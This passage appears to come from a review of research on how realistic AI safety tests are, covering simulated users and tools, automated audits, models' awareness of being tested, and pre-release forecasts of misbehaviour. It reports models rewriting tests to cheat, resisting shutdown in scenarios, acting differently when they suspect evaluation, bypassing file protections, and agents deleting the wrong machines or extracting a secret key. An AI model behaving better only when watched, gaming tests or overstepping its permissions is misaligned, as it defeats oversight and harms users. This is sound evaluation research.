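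Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected favouritism, even though it changed the ranking of the agents. The combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for unaltered ones.

The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, though the researchers had also chosen those faults. Their statistics on the behaviour of whole groups of users still missed the early stopping, because the unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real people did and cutting its sessions short made it look more realistic.

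They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. This is fairly direct evidence that the most realistic simulator may not be the most useful. However, the ranking is not fully independent, because the same language model labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, and its errors could affect both sets of labels.

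A simulator can match the overall success rate seen with human users even if the agent fails on entirely different tasks, so *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares individual sessions. It measures how often the human and simulated versions of the same session both succeed or both fail, and whether the failures have the same cause.

Simulated tools need similar checks. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replayed 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace app, on simulated versions of its tools. A simulator built only from the app's documentation returned generic error messages where the real tools gave specific error codes. An agent in the simulation would not see the codes it could have used to correct its mistakes.

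Replacing real tools with simulated ones can make tests only modestly less accurate on ordinary tasks. In *Gecko* (2026), an AI judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs when the agent had used real tools and 91.3% when it had used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. These figures measure the judge's accuracy, not whether the agent took the same actions with both kinds of tools.

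### Human ratings of safety scenarios

Replacing the simulation with the real version is much harder in a safety test, because doing so may involve emptying someone's bank account or deleting a company's files. Researchers have mostly asked people to judge the simulation instead.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) describes an early example, ToolEmu. GPT-4 simulated tools such as a bank account or a computer terminal by inventing their responses, and a language model also searched the transcripts for dangerous mistakes. Human reviewers judged that roughly two-thirds of the failures it found could really occur. Reviewing only the failures can reveal false alarms, but not cases where an agent passes the simulated test and would fail with real tools.

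Two annotators rated 160 of SAGE's 960 generated scenarios on realism, tool design, and whether the scenario matched its type of risk. In 95.9% of their judgments, all three ratings were at least 3 out of 5, a fairly low bar that the scale defined as "acceptable". The developers chose the 160 scenarios by their order after filtering instead of at random, so the sample may have been better than average if the filter put the best ones first.

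To check the judge, GPT-5.4, other annotators labelled 160 transcripts safe or unsafe. Their labels matched the judge's 78.1% of the time, about as often as two people reading the same transcript agreed with each other (80%). Many of the disputed cases are probably ambiguous, but the disagreement still makes the reported failure rates less certain.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used a larger group of raters. They built 904 safety scenarios, some by hand and some with automated tools, including Petri. One hundred people rated a sample of 100 scenarios, giving average scores of 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. The reported "overall realism" score is higher, at 4.10, because it also includes ratings for clarity, relevance and whether the scenario tests the intended behaviour, and an unrealistic scenario can still score well on these.

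None of these ratings establishes predictive validity, because people rate the situation and not what the model will do in it. A rater may find a permit file believable, yet the model may respond to a detail the rater did not notice. In the reading tests, experts approved of the generated questions at least as often as the human-written ones, but the scores and one of the rankings changed. Plausibility is also weak evidence of the base rate, since a believable mistake in a permit file may be common or very rare.

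Studies of ordinary tasks give good reason to expect errors in a safety test, but not to predict their direction, so testers cannot simply use the errors found in customer service to correct a safety result. Simulated customers were too cooperative, which usually made the agent look better. In SAGE, the simulated user pushes for the unsafe action in every scenario, which could make a model look worse than it would with ordinary users. But a determined human attacker might be more inventive than the simulated one, in which case the test would make the model look too safe.

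SAGE's developers accept that tests in real environments are still necessary. They propose adding unreliable tools and ambiguous information to the simulation, then moving selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and finally to monitored workplaces where a person must approve any risky action. If the same model handled the same permit file in the simulation and in a copy of a real permit system, testers could directly count false alarms and cases of false confidence.

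## Whether models act differently when a scenario looks like a test

A permit file that convinces human raters may still look staged to the model processing it. Researchers have tried to measure how recognisable their scenarios are as tests, and whether more realistic ones give different results. Much of this work uses automated audits, and Anthropic's testing kit Petri is the usual starting point.

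### How an automated audit works

In a Petri audit, the auditor model plays every part except that of the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. The auditor sends the user's messages, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), invents the tools and makes up their outputs. If the seed instruction is to test whether a coding assistant will cheat, the auditor might ask it to fix a program that does not exist. When the assistant opens a file, the auditor writes the contents.

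The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, often because the model has refused or remarked that it may be in a test. One audit can therefore include both attempts where the model suspects a test and attempts where it doesn't, which complicates the counting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what happened in the last attempt, in any attempt, and on average. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

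### Three measures of realism

The simplest measure is how often the model mentions being tested, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. Such remarks are direct evidence of awareness, but the count depends on how much of the reasoning testers can read. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge found clear signs of awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts and 2.6% of the summarised ones.

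The number of answers counted as showing test awareness also depends on the judge's instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a judge score answers from two open models on two scales. Roughly 3% to 6% of the fully trained models' answers showed any sign of awareness on a cautious four-point scale, compared with 57% to 67% on a scale from 0 to 100.

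If a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model is acting as it would in ordinary use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detectable remark about testing from its reasoning, and the model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points.

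For a second measure, a judge rates the finished transcript, for instance from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings clustered at the extremes and that it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

They prefer the *realism win rate*. A judge sees one audit transcript and one real transcript, and has to pick the real one:

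realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real) ÷ (all pairs)

If the judge compares an audit with 25 real sessions and picks the audit 8 times, the win rate is 32%. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the win rate will be about 50% on average. Comparing transcripts avoids having to decide what a rating of 6 means, but the result depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. If they are all routine bug fixes, the judge can guess that the more dramatic transcript is the test.

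The win rate also measures what a judge can work out when asked, which may differ from what the tested model noticed during its task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to distinguish transcripts as something closer to an upper bound. The upper bound depends on the judge, because a more capable model might spot clues that the judge missed.

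### Real code and a shutdown notice

Kissane and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In five scenarios, the auditor asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests. One of the tests was impossible to pass with an honest fix, but the model could cheat by rewriting it. The researchers ran each scenario ten times per condition, and another copy of Sonnet 4.5 compared the audits with real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

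The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. When the judge spotted an audit, it often cited a project that looked "too clean", but it did so much less once the auditor used real code. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

That is mildly reassuring about earlier coding audits, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 50 audits per condition, a cheating rate near 50% would have to change by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The judge still identified the audit in two-thirds of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure which situation they are in, and these audits fell far short of that certainty. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly with realism, but the margin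 of error was wide.

Real materials helped much less when the stakes were higher. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 receives an alert that a newer model is about to replace it, and it has the chance to prevent its own shutdown. With real materials alone, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%. Adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, and the situation was still unusual, since coding assistants are not normally in charge of their own shutdown.

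### When the stakes reveal the test

A model may suspect a test because of flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that returns an implausible result, or because of the task itself. Souly and colleagues call the first *environment-driven* awareness and the second *task-driven* awareness. To separate the two, they took ordinary tasks from their institute's Claude Code sessions and re-created them in a careful imitation of the program. The tested models could barely distinguish the re-creations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time.

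The same imitation was much less convincing when the task gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Models identified these tests far more accurately, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise attributes models' awareness of being tested more to the plausibility of the task than to the realism of the scenario.

High stakes can make a scenario look like a test. This is a problem for safety testing because testers can correct an implausible tool result, but they can't remove the stakes from a test of high-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but the result is less informative because the models recognised the sabotage tests more easily than the routine ones.

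A well-made audit can still have a low win rate. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts, and it tended to label harmful conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, as tests and routine coding sessions as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When the researchers sent real harmful requests to Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 1% of responses mentioned a possible test. The shutdown scenario's low score may therefore be partly due to a general suspicion of anything dangerous, which would also arise in a real situation.

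### Experiments in which behaviour changed

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, reported large effects of realism. They took 371 role-playing prompts that tempt a model to lie and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one seven times in the style of an ordinary user. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, picked the version that looked least like a test. Six models answered both the originals and the rewritten prompts:

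| Model | Change in deceptive answers | Change in honest answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −39.1 points | +16.7 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −35.6 | +13.2 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −29.1 | +31.5 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −23.5 | +5.1 | +18.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | −22.6 | +7.8 | +14.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B | −2.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Deception fell by about 25 percentage points on average when the prompt looked less artificial, so the original test, taken at face value, produced many false alarms. The changes for the smallest model were not statistically significant.

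The rewriting changed more than the style, though. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, then has the manager ask what happened. Claude answered in character, with an excuse about technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends honesty. Because the task changed from role-play to advice, a model could answer the two prompts differently without considering whether it was being tested. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand that the rewrites kept the original intent, but the published examples make it hard to attribute the whole effect to realism.

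*Steering* avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to test awareness, then push the activity along or against it. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), two open models responded in opposite ways. QwQ carried out 36% of harmful tasks without steering, 56% when steered towards awareness and 29% when steered away from it. Qwen3 carried out 20% without steering and 42% when steered away from awareness. A test that both models recognised would therefore make QwQ look more dangerous than it is and Qwen3 look safer than it is.

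The kind of test a model suspects may explain part of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. Test awareness therefore includes at least two beliefs that lead to different behaviour.

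Evidence suggests that tests make Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it is. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. But a feature for "suspicious content" may also help a model notice a scam, so suppressing it could worsen behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Strong steering of this kind can also break a model. Heidari and colleagues, for example, got empty answers from Qwen3-32B at some settings.

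The other experiments they review had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on the benchmark results of open reasoning models. There is no standard way yet to correct a test score for a model's awareness of being tested, because even the direction of the correction varies from model to model.

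### More realistic audits are also different audits

Making an audit more realistic usually also changes what the model has a chance to do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more concrete seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity to act, because the new scenarios placed it later and surrounded it with mundane material.

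In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues went further. Before each of the auditor's moves, a copy of the tested model criticises several possible versions and picks the one that seems most like real use. They ran 149 seeds on four models:

| Model tested | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
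| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The refined audits were longer, subtler and more gradual for all four models. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits but sometimes went along with similar harm in the refined ones, where it was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

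These results are useful to a developer because harm hidden in routine work probably resembles real misuse more than a user openly announcing a harmful plan does. However, they do not isolate the effect of a model believing that a situation is real. The refined audits also departed further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, although audits that stayed close to the original purpose still showed the gains in realism.

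Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested models inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. On 24 coding seeds, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Adding the criticism method raised GPT-5.5's rate to 9%. The gap also appeared on less dramatic tasks. When the researchers re-created 50 real coding tasks, neither method alone raised the win rate of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. These newer models could apparently still detect flaws in the simulated environment, whereas the models that Souly and colleagues tested had mostly failed to distinguish re-created tasks from real ones.

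### Continuing a real session

An auditor has to invent less of the scenario if the audit starts partway through real work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from public projects, cut each one at a suitable point and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. They tested whether three models would go beyond what the user had authorised, for example by unlocking a protected file or using a colleague's login.

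In a subset of 90 audits that continued real sessions, the win rate was 42%, compared with 43% for those sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch. The models' outputs contained possible expressions of suspicion in 5 of the 900 audits, a rate no higher than the 1 in 100 found in the untouched sessions.

However, much of each transcript the judge read came from the real session, which partly accounts for a score close to the original's. The 90 audits continued only ten different sessions. DeepSeek V4 Flash also served as both the judge and the writer of the continuations, and a stronger judge might have found more flaws. Because win rates depend on the judge, they are hardly comparable across studies. An ordinary synthetic audit scored 29% here, while Kissane and colleagues' synthetic audits scored 4.6% with their judge.

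The audits still often produced the behaviour they were designed to test for. When a file was read-only, the models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of cases. An explicit project rule against this reduced the figure to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 cases. Kimi K3 was also the model most likely to edit files when the user had only asked a question. This synthetic result agrees qualitatively with what its developer, Moonshot AI, has independently reported, that the model can be excessively proactive.

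The method works best for faults that could plausibly occur in an ordinary session. In a real session about a website, an auditor has no natural way to introduce a shutdown notice or a plot to sabotage research. Lim and Neo also found that in some audits the auditor never presented the temptation to the model, which makes the audit more natural but leaves nothing to measure.

### A model that waits for real danger

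A more basic objection is that a safety test has to be safe, however good the simulation, so testers limit the harm that the model can do. Useful work, however, often requires real power, such as access to a company's servers. A model disposed to cause harm could behave well unless it had clear evidence that its power was real. It would only need to recognise a few real opportunities with confidence, not every test.

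An average win rate could easily miss a model that misbehaves only when it can tell a session is real. Suppose a judge can't distinguish 99% of real high-stakes sessions from tests, but the other 1% contain something no tester could fake. The win rate would be 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%, yet a model could still misbehave only in that 1%. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of getting away with it.

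They also reply that if a high-stakes task makes a model suspect a test, the same task should make it suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the test may still be representative. The harmful WildChat conversations that Sonnet 4.5 mistook for tests support this, and Ahlqvist and colleagues note that models voice suspicion about as often in OpenAI's replayed conversations as in live traffic. A model that is never sure whether it is being tested may never judge it safe to misbehave.

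The reply is convincing for models that react to the general look of a situation, as current ones mostly seem to. It is weaker for a model that can look for proof, for example by checking whether a payment has arrived. Suspicion during real use is also not always reassuring, because a model like QwQ, which complied more when it thought it was in a test, could do real damage while believing that nothing was at stake.

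To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same model the same tasks in tests and in real use, and record both what it did and how sure it was that the situation was real. A developer could take live coding sessions and randomly continue some with real tools and others with simulated copies. Bypassing a locked file would be a good behaviour to measure first, because it is common and usually reversible. If a rarer fault occurred in 1% of simulated sessions and 2% of real ones, the developer would need about 2,300 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

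Researchers can't responsibly give a model a real opportunity to commit a catastrophic act, so they can't compare its behavior there with its behavior in a test. Requiring a person to approve the final step would make the session safe, but a capable model might notice that. Researchers can instead train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular sign of real use, then check whether their audits expose the misbehavior. Success would show that the audits can catch a difference the researchers planted, but a model that developed such a difference without deliberate training might respond to a sign they hadn't considered.

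## Forecasts of misbehaviour made before a model's release and checked afterwards

Common kinds of misbehaviour are easier to check in real use than catastrophic ones, because every popular chatbot has millions of ordinary conversations in which it could invent facts, mislead a user or help with something illegal. A developer can forecast how often a new model will do these things, then release it and count how often it does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a method they call *deployment simulation* to make such forecasts for GPT-5.4, and applied it retrospectively to earlier releases.

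These tests take their situations from real conversations with an older model, and the new model writes only the reply. The results show how accurately a test can predict real rates of misbehaviour when its situations are real, but they can't show whether an invented scenario, such as the contradictory permit file, predicts anything.

### Replaying a conversation

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, asks what the hotels would cost in total, and then thanks it. The researchers pick one of the user's messages at random. If they pick the second, they delete everything after it and have GPT-5.4 answer it. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judges whether the new reply shows any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 20 in 100,000 new replies misstate what a tool returned, that rate is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.

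An automated audit also searches the new replies for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers write grading instructions for anything important it finds, then freeze the instructions and the forecasts. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The "actual" rates are therefore also the grader's judgements. If the grader is equally strict with both sets of replies, its errors do little harm to the comparison, but both rates could still be wrong. To judge dishonest kinds of misbehaviour, the grader relies heavily on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If a model's intentions did not appear in that reasoning, the model would look honest in both the forecast and the check.

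Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March. All the users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

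Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a new model would influence each other over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

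### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release. It runs each new model on deliberately difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Williams and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a category would become more or less common from one release to the next. For the replay method, they compared simulations of the new and old models, so any bias that affected both simulations would largely cancel out.

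In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted all three predictions as wrong. Without those cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference of two predictions, both about violent wrongdoing. The extremism cases do show a weakness of fixed prompts, though. Once every model passes them all, they can't show which model is worse. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, neither much better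 than a coin toss.

The simulated rate changed by a factor of 1.5 in 12 of the 27 disallowed-content comparisons, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12. This is probably the best evidence that replay can help a developer decide whether to release a model, because the developer can see changes in simulated rates before the release but not changes in real ones.

### Predicting the rate itself

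Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast as

error = larger rate ÷ smaller rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by that factor. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

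In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 for both methods. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour, such as concealed uncertainty, are always much more common than others, such as extremism.

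These categories show how differently the two methods could perform:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
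| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But replay also predicted that fabricated facts would become less than half as common, and they became more common.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would forecast better than the previous release's rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count, which heavily penalises a forecast near zero for something that turns out to be common. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the hypothesis. The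 average depends heavily on a few categories. Replay would have scored better on average without the fabricated-facts category, though nobody had a reason to exclude that category beforehand.

Replay was more accurate than the previous release's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly built into the comparison, since assuming no change works badly where the change was large. A sensible developer would use both, treating the previous release's rate as the starting point and a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

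### Why the calculator-hacking forecast was so low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later took older conversations from GPT-5, which did not have this habit, and replayed them using GPT-5.1. Their automated audit detected the fault, so a replay can reveal a new fault even if the original conversations contain no examples of it. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour, which was the only important new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in those releases.

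To find out why the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the researchers took conversations from GPT-5.4's real use and replayed them with the same model. The users' messages were the same kind as in real use, so any remaining difference between the replay and real use, apart from chance, had to come from the simulation. Comparing the replay with the original forecast showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

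If the simulation had reproduced the live product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main mismatch was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. Even when a replay uses a real conversation and the right model, a small difference in how the product runs can hide most cases of a fault.

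Changes in what users ask had a smaller effect, but not a negligible one. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between consecutive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers drew conversations from long periods for variety, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

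### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts. But by then GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks, so the new forecasts came too late to affect the decision to release it.

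After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the predictions from the difficult prompts, and they had copied down GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes had made replay look better than it was. The p-values show how much these changes mattered, with smaller values giving stronger evidence for replay:

| Version of the forecasts | Compared with the last release's rates | Compared with difficult prompts |
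|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the results were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues also say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since the April figures alone would have looked much better.

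The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are even weaker evidence, because the researchers made them when those models were already in use. Outsiders can't repeat any of this work, because it uses private conversations.

### Whether the model recognises a replay

A replayed conversation should look less like a test than an invented one, because a real person wrote the user's messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

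The conventional evaluations included mathematics exams, coding benchmarks and tests for deception. Many were recognisable as tests from their format, such as a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

Unprompted reasoning showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of the runs in two groups of alignment evaluations. In replayed conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

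In this check, GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations, whereas a forecast for a new model uses conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might notice that those replies don't sound like its own, and the check could not detect that problem. The check also provides little evidence about dangerous situations, because replay covers only those that users have already created.

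### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model often only has to write text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, and tested this approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

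A model that has to invent every tool result makes mistakes that a judge can spot. In a comparison of real and replayed endings to the same session, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
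- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the realism win rate rose to 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%. These simulations are much more convincing than most synthetic audits that other researchers have tested, but part of the success may be specific to this judge. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, and both used GPT-5.4. In two later rounds with a newer judge and newer models under test, the win rate was about 42%.

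More importantly, the simulated tools need to lead to the same amount of misbehaviour as real ones. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. This supports using the simulator for behaviours common enough to count.

### What happened with later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has published few checks of forecasts against later use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". The card reported forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates.

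In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this and promises to make such checks possible in future. It forecasts only two statistically significant changes in disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models: a rise of about 40% in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health replies. OpenAI used a lenient standard of significance and did not adjust for testing many categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

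The same document also has a more useful check, on coding agents. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the new model, it found increases similar in size to those predicted. In one real case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later admitted that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

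This supports the coding forecasts, but OpenAI gives no figures for the real increase. Some of the replayed sessions also came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer replaying only sessions from the previous model would not have had those examples of how people use the new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the models were equally likely to receive a flag. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

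However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. The last figure is not directly comparable because the original sessions came from several models. Even so, replayed coding work now seems less free of test awareness than GPT-5.2's replayed chats were. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

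### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to let researchers publish. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time.

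Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For the dishonest kinds of misbehaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Forecasts based on WildChat are much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more OpenAI models to the analysis. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, because 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. But the conversations are also a poor match for agents' work, since about two-thirds contain no more than two user messages and 3% are only a greeting.

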